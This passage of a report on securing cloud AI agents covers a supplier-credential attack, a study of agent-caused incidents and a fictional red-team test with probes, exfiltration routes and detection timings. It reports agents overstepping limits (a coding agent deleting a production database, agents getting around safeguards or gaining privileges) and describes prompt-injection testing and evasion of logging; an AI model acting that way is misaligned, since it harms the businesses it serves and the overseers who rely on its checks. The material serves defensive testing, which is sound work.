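Most of the roles were no longer in use. In a majority of the affected accounts that Morrow and colleagues examined, the attacker made the only requests from Qubole's account in October. Those customers could probably have deleted the role without breaking anything. AWS's analyser can list unused roles, but a role drops off that list once an attacker uses it, so customers needed to act on the list before 14 October.

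Customers who still needed Qubole had weaker options. A trust policy that named one identity would have blocked the first user the attacker controlled, which the researchers never saw doing legitimate work, but it might not have blocked the second, which Qubole also used for its normal traffic. Restricting the role to Qubole's usual network addresses looks more promising, because the attacker connected through a commercial VPN and a rented server. Narrower permissions would have limited the theft even if both checks failed.

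Sentra, a data security company, noticed suspicious activity at several customers, recognised that the attacks were connected, and told Wiz, the cloud security company where Morrow and colleagues work. A single customer might have struggled to notice anything wrong because the requests came from a supplier it trusted. Customers without S3 data events or access logs may know that someone entered their account and listed its buckets, but not which files they lost.

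### Damage without an attacker

An agent with too many permissions can also do harm without an outside attacker. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify cases where agents caused damage and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

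In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but after a problem with a credential, it sent a deletion command to the live system. The deletion took nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup. An outbound allowlist would probably not have blocked the command, because it was an ordinary call to the company's hosting provider, which the list would normally have to allow. A credential that could not delete production data would have prevented the loss.

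Halamish and Tokarev do not state what share of the 188 cases involved permissions the task did not need. The nearest figure is a category of 59 incidents (31% of 188) that combines weak access control, agents getting around safeguards, and agents gaining extra privileges. This is not the share of over-permissioned agents, because the category mixes several causes and unneeded permissions may have contributed to cases in other categories, such as the 65 deletions. The three main categories also add up to 218 cases rather than 188.

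Some of the cases have little to do with agents in cloud accounts, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. Others may be duplicates, such as three incidents in which agents stuck in loops ran up bills of exactly $47,000. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Wider use of coding agents probably explains part of the rise, but greater public interest would also produce more reports. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security.

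The collection is good evidence that this kind of damage happens in many companies, but it can't show how often. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many agents were in use and how many tasks they completed without causing damage.

### What reaches the public record

Attackers have exploited many of the weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in their own accounts. They have taken credentials from metadata services, searched secrets stores, gained the permissions of more privileged roles by running code under them, and switched off invocation logging. Incidents also show effects that an experiment can't, such as days of recovery or having to replace credentials across a company.

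However, none of the five attacks in the table began with a prompt injection against a cloud agent, so they are better evidence of what happens after someone steals an agent's credentials than of how often such thefts will occur.

Reported incidents are also skewed towards attacks that are easy to see. Running models on a victim's account adds to the bill, and extortionists have to make themselves known to the victim, but copying one password may leave only a single ordinary line in a log. Sysdig could read the prompts only of thieves who had not checked for invocation logging, so its account of what thieves do is based on the careless ones. In SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a panel of security experts points out that nobody had told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to be stealthy. Their activity was conspicuous and repetitive, which made it easier to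 detect, and the panel advises companies to rehearse against a stealthy attacker.

Many companies doubt they would notice an incident involving an AI agent. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had low or no confidence. Only 8% said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Some of the remaining 92% may not know, but the answers suggest that published cases are a small part of the total.

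Companies that notice an incident may keep it private. Halamish and Tokarev expect this to be especially common for exposed secrets and excessive permissions, because a company can often fix them before anyone outside finds out. Many of the public accounts come from security vendors, which usually have an interest in dramatic findings. Attacks that a narrow role or an allowlist stops at the first step rarely become public, so public accounts can't be used to estimate how often these controls succeed.

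## A worked test of one deployment

A company can test whether its own controls would hold, which it can't learn from public incidents. In this example, the invoice company tests its support agent, which has gained some tools since its first version. The agent reads invoices and help articles from a document bucket, does calculations in a code interpreter, and opens tickets in a system that an outside supplier runs. The agent and the interpreter connect to the company's VPC, where a network firewall allows only approved hosts. The deployment is fictional, and all its numbers, including the test results, are illustrative.

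The testers assume an attacker has already compromised the agent's machine, so they start with their own code running on it. They plan 12 probes, each a harmless imitation of one step in an attack.

### Permission to test

Before the test, someone with authority over the cloud account signs an authorisation that lists the accounts, the dates, the permitted probes and the people who can stop the test. Without it, the testers may be breaking the law, and defenders who catch them cannot quickly tell them from intruders.

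AWS lets customers run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on their own accounts without its approval. It forbids security tests of its own services and of infrastructure outside the customer's account. Customers must ask permission for other "simulated events", including exercises by red teams (attackers), blue teams (defenders) and purple teams (both working together).

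Cobalt's *What Is AWS Penetration Testing* adds that any test involving remote command and control needs prior approval. Its list of services that customers may test without approval does not include Bedrock. DeepStrike, which like Cobalt sells penetration tests, gives the same rule on command and control and says that requests for covert simulations must arrive at least two weeks ahead. AWS's help page gives a longer deadline of 14 business days, but in connection with network stress tests.

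The invoice company's test falls between these categories. Testing a role's permissions is ordinary penetration testing, but the company also wants to know whether its defenders notice the activity, and some probes contact an outside server. The safe choice is to send AWS the request three weeks ahead and describe in it the probes that contact the outside server.

Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers don't need to notify Google of a test that affects only their own projects. Microsoft has not required approval for penetration tests on Azure since June 2017. Its *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages customers to test their monitoring and to try to get past an AI system's restrictions, but bans denial-of-service tests and access to anyone else's data. The cloud providers' rules don't cover the ticket system, so the company also needs permission from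 that system's supplier, or a separate test account on it.

The authorisation also lists stop conditions. The testers stop if:

- a real customer's data appears in a result
- a probe reaches an account or company that the authorisation doesn't name
- the agent stops answering customers properly
- they find signs of a real intruder
- they find a flaw in the provider's own service

In the last case, AWS asks testers to contact its security team immediately. Microsoft lets customers try to break out of some shared containers, but anyone who succeeds must report it at once and go no further.

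### Dummy data

Before the test, the company sets up dummy resources so that the testers never need to open a real payroll file. It puts a file with invented names in the payroll bucket and a fake password in the secrets store. It also creates a dummy customer with a few tickets and a decoy interpreter with its own role. If the agent's role can read the dummy payroll file, it can probably read the real files in the same bucket.

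This works only if IAM treats the dummy like the real file. A policy may depend on a file's name, its labels or its encryption key, so the dummy needs to match on all three. Suppose the company encrypts its payroll files with a key that the agent's role can't use. The role could still open an unencrypted dummy, and the testers would wrongly report that the agent can read payroll files.

Each dummy contains a different random string. If one turns up in the model invocation log or at the testers' nameserver, the testers know which dummy it came from. After the test, they can search for the strings to find any copies that need deleting.

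The testers also register a new domain and run its server and nameserver themselves. That way no data is sent to anyone else's machine, and they can check the server's log to see what arrived.

### Where to test, and whom to warn

Cobalt recommends a separate AWS environment so that a test doesn't disrupt the real service. Huang (2025), who led the writing of the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to red-teaming agents, likewise lists protected test environments among the preparations for a test. In a copy of the deployment, testers can safely try attacks that might do lasting harm, such as planting false memories in the agent.

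But a copy can be safer than the original without anyone noticing. AWS had narrowed AgentCore's default role by the end of September 2026, so a copy deployed in December may pass probes that a production agent deployed in spring would fail. Copies also tend to lack the company's other agents and forgotten roles, and their alerts may not reach anybody.

The invoice company therefore rehearses the probes in a copy of the deployment before running them in production. One probe tries to switch off the model invocation log, so an administrator stands by to switch it back on in case the probe succeeds.

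The company also has to decide whether to warn its defenders about the test. Defenders look harder when they have been warned, so their results show what the monitoring can reveal to someone who is already searching. Testing them without warning shows what they would notice on a normal day, but they may cut off the agent during working hours. The company runs the unwarned test first, because an earlier warning would affect how the defenders behaved. It tells only two managers on the team, who can call off the response before it does damage. The warned exercise comes afterwards, when testers and defenders go through the probes together and improve the alert rules.

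### Twelve probes

The testers first compare the role's permissions with the agent's task, using the same checks as for a default role, and choose permissions that the agent doesn't need. They try these only on the dummies and decoys, then send the outbound probes. For each action, they record the time to the second, the machine, the identity, the resource, the result and the request identifier that AWS returned. They leave half an hour between probes so that they can match a late alert to the probe that triggered it.

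The defenders use only their ordinary dashboards and alerts. A day after the last probe, they hand over a list of what they noticed, and only then do the testers show them the action log. The last column gives the highest of the four outcomes, from "not recorded" to "alerted", that each probe reached:

| Probe (illustration) | Result | Highest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy payroll file | Got through | Recorded |
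| Read the dummy password | Got through | Recorded |
| Run harmless code in the decoy interpreter | Got through | Not recorded |
| Open the dummy customer's ticket from another customer's session | Got through | Recorded |
| Use the role's credentials from the testers' own computer | Got through | Alerted after 22 minutes |
| Look up a fresh name under the testers' domain | Got through | Not recorded |
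| Write an invented file to a bucket in the testers' second account | Got through | Not recorded |
| Request a page from the testers' domain | Prevented | On a dashboard |
| Request a page by numeric address | Prevented | On a dashboard |
| Create an access key for a dummy user | Prevented | Recorded |
| Create a code tool with a stronger role | Prevented | Recorded |
| Switch off the model invocation log | Prevented | Alerted after 4 minutes |

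Wildcards in the role's permissions let the testers reach the payroll file, the password and the decoy interpreter. The firewall blocked both web requests, but it doesn't inspect DNS lookups through the VPC's resolver, and the company had no endpoint policy to stop the write to the outside bucket. The company's audit log did not record that write because both the bucket and the identity belonged to the testers' second account. The other two unrecorded probes would have appeared in logs that the company had not switched on.

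### Why one of seven matters more than nine of 12

| Outcome (illustration) | All 12 probes | The 7 that got through | The 5 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| On a dashboard | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Alerted | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each row includes the probes in the rows below it. The defenders most needed to hear about the seven probes that got through, but they received an alert for only one of them (14%). The company could truthfully say that it logged nine of the 12 probes (75%), but five of those nine had already failed, and most of the log lines would have stayed unread.

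The 75% is also easy to inflate. If the testers had added ten web requests that the firewall blocks and logs, the company would have recorded 19 of 22 probes, or 86%, but the one-in-seven figure would be the same and the deployment would be no safer.

After an attack, investigators could reconstruct four of the seven successful steps from the logs, but they might never learn of the other three.

Four of the five prevented probes raised no alert, which is also a gap. An attacker whose web request fails will try something else, and in this deployment a DNS lookup would have worked. An alert on the failed request would have given the defenders a chance to intervene before that. At Hugging Face, staff had ignored several days of blocked attempts.

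An alert on every refusal would cause too many false alarms, because agents sometimes request the wrong file by mistake. The company should start with alerts on refused actions that the agent never needs to take, such as creating an access key.

The results are best treated as a list of things to fix. The testers chose the probes because they suspected weaknesses, so none of these fractions estimates how often the company would catch a real attacker.

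### Time to alert

An alert helps only if it arrives while there is still something to save. The testers can calculate the delay from their action log:

> time to alert = when a responsible person saw the message − when the testers acted

The two alerts took 4 and 22 minutes. Their average of 13 minutes is misleading because it leaves out the ten probes that raised no alert. Most of the seven probes that got through raised no alert within a day.

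The 22-minute alert concerned stolen credentials. If the testers took three minutes to copy the dummy payroll file with those credentials, the alert would have arrived 19 minutes after the theft, although it could still have limited what the thief did next. Unit 42's AI attacker finished its whole attack in two to three minutes, so the company can't rely on a person to interrupt this kind of theft.

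Splitting the delay into parts shows where time could be saved. The log entry took 6 minutes to arrive, the rule ran 5 minutes later, and the person on duty opened the message 11 minutes after that. Running the rule sooner would save at most 5 minutes, while a louder pager might save more.

Huang suggests similar measures, including response time, time to containment and the number of malicious actions that go undetected. The company has to define "undetected" before using the last measure, because the count here is three if it means unrecorded and ten if it means nobody received an alert. Huang also recommends cutting the normal alert channel to see whether a backup works, and delaying the human response to see whether the alert goes to someone else.

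### What 30 failed injections prove

The company also wants to know whether an outsider could take over the agent. The testers hide instructions in 30 supplier documents, and the model ignores all of them. This is good news, but a test this small could easily miss a weakness.

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

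> (1 − p)^30 = 0.05
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n attempts without a success, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 30 attempts, that is 10%. The testers would need 300 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%, and 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

The true rate may be far below 10%, but a patient attacker can exploit even a low one. If the rate were 1%, the agent would pass a 30-attempt test 74% of the time.

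The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Thirty versions of one trick provide little more evidence than a single attempt. In Heaton's account of Claude Code, 720 injections failed, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but a targeted attack then succeeded more than half the time.

IAM, by contrast, returns the same decision for the same request until somebody changes the policy or the circumstances it depends on, so the testers learn almost as much from one attempt as they would from 300. The company therefore can't use the model's 30 refusals in place of the 12 probes.

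Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows how the two kinds of test fit together. Milliman, a consulting firm, built an AI travel agent and had the security company DeepKeep attack it only through its public address. DeepKeep got the agent to insert fake records and add a column to its hotel database. Milliman then tried DeepKeep's filter on users' messages, which blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. The filter is useful, but a database account without permission to alter tables would have prevented the new column whatever the model did. Testers with access only to the public address can't check which permissions the agent's database account has.

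### Ranking the fixes

The company now has to decide which of several problems to fix first. Cobalt suggests ranking them by severity or business impact. This works well for separate faults, but here it could put the stolen credentials ahead of the broad role that makes them valuable to an attacker.

Another way is to count attack paths. A path is a complete route from the compromised agent to data in the attacker's hands. Four of the successful probes gave access to data: the payroll file, the password, the decoy interpreter and the other customer's ticket. The other three provided a way out: DNS lookups, an outside bucket and stolen credentials. AWS credentials don't open the ticket system, but every other combination works:

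> 4 sources × 3 exits − 1 = 11 paths

| Fix (illustration) | Paths it breaks | Paths it breaks once the role is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Name the buckets, secrets and interpreters that the role may use | 9 | Already done |
| Add a DNS allowlist | 4 | 1 |
| Add an endpoint policy | 4 | 1 |
| Accept the role's credentials only from the company's network | 3 | 0 |
| Check which customer is asking before opening a ticket | 2 | 2 |

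Narrowing the role comes first because it breaks nine of the 11 paths. The company then has to recount how many of the remaining paths each other fix would break, because many of those fixes would break the same nine. The ticket check moves from last place to second because it breaks the remaining two.

Closing the three exits would also break all 11, but an attacker could still get small items out through the agent's replies, as NVIDIA's testers did. Fixes at the source close that route too.

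The count is crude because it treats a DNS route that would need months to move a payroll archive the same as a bucket that could receive it in minutes. It also leaves out data the agent needs, such as invoices, which an attacker could still steal through any open exit. The company should therefore eventually restrict the role to its own network, even though this fix scores zero in the last column.

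Better alerts don't block any attack paths, so they need a separate list. The easiest improvement is to leave the dummy password and payroll file in place and raise an alert whenever anyone reads either one. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so there should be very few false alarms.

### Retesting and permission drift

After the first two fixes, the testers repeat all 12 probes. If the fixes work, nine are now prevented and three still get through. The testers also rerun the agent's normal jobs to check that the narrower role hasn't broken any of them.

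The testers should use a new domain and new dummy strings for each retest. An administrator might have blocked their old domain instead of adding an allowlist, and a retest with the same domain would pass.

A clean retest result goes out of date as the deployment changes. Suppose the agent can't open an invoice in a new bucket, and an administrator fixes this by letting the role read every bucket. Until someone reverses the change, the agent can read the payroll file again. The gradual buildup of unneeded permissions is called permission drift. It can also happen without any edit to the role, because the role keeps a tool's permissions after the company retires the tool. Torkura points out that models, prompts and document stores change as well.

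Probes with a yes-or-no answer are the easiest to automate. The company can run them after each change that might affect the result:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| A role or trust policy | The dummy reads, the decoy interpreter, and the attempts to create a key or a tool |
| A network rule or route | The web requests, the lookup, the write to the second account, and the use of credentials from outside |
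| A log setting or alert rule | The attempt to switch off the log, and one other probe that should raise an alert |
| A new tool or connector | All 12 probes, plus new ones for the tool |
| A new model or prompt | The injection attempts |

A new model doesn't change what IAM allows, so the last row needs no infrastructure probes. Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which the Cloud Security Alliance assessed in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), automate part of the injection testing.

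AWS's *Conduct proactive exploratory security testing activities* explains that a deployment pipeline, the system that moves new code into production, can start a penetration test and wait for approval before it continues. AWS recommends automating repetitive baseline tests so that human testers can focus on complex scenarios. The company should also run the probes every night, because an administrator can edit a role by hand without going through the pipeline.

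Automated probes can make the monitoring worse if defenders learn to ignore the alerts they trigger. Exempting the probes' identity from the alert rules could let an attacker who stole that identity work undetected. It is better to let the alert fire, have a program match it to the scheduled probe, and page someone if an expected alert fails to arrive.

### The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP guides

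The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) sorts the threats to agents into 12 categories. The invoice company's probes belong mostly to three: hijacked authorisation, blast radius and untraceable actions. The guide also covers poisoned knowledge bases, manipulated memory, invented answers, exhausted resources and compromised software packages. Poisoned knowledge and memory should be tested next, because the agent reads suppliers' documents.

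The guide is stricter than the example in two ways. It requires testers to check that an agent loses temporary permissions when a task ends, and that every action can be traced to a user, service or organisation. In the example, the password read counts as recorded if a log line shows that the agent's role did it, even if nobody can tell whose session caused it.

The guide gives less help with acting on the results. Its scope excludes risk prioritisation and mitigation, although its closing outline includes ranking findings by severity and developing fixes. Many of its steps include sample prompts for the agent. If the model refuses one, the request never reaches IAM, so the tester still has to test the permission directly.

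OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing* describes the guide as a joint work of the two bodies. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security standards, also lists ten risks for agents, which Milliman used to classify its findings. The invoice company's probes mainly concern two of these risks, "identity and privilege abuse" and "tool misuse". These labels make it easier to compare reports from different testers. In October 2026, OWASP added a red-teaming manual for generative AI with an eight-phase method.

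Torkura reads an OWASP framework as placing attack tests mainly before release, and argues that cloud systems also need them afterwards. Torkura's company sells continuous testing, but the argument is sound, and OWASP's other publications largely support it. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) calls for a "lifecycle-wide approach" with continuous feedback. OWASP's 2025 guide to securing agents recommends regular red-team exercises, checks in the deployment pipeline and monitoring of running agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance*. Huang recommends testing before and after deployment. Milliman wants a red-team test before production but warns against treating it as a one-time check.

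Before release, the invoice company could have found the wildcards in the role and the missing endpoint policy without putting any customer's data at risk. It could hardly have measured the 22-minute delay then, because the measurement required production logs, a live alert rule and a person on duty who didn't know about the test.
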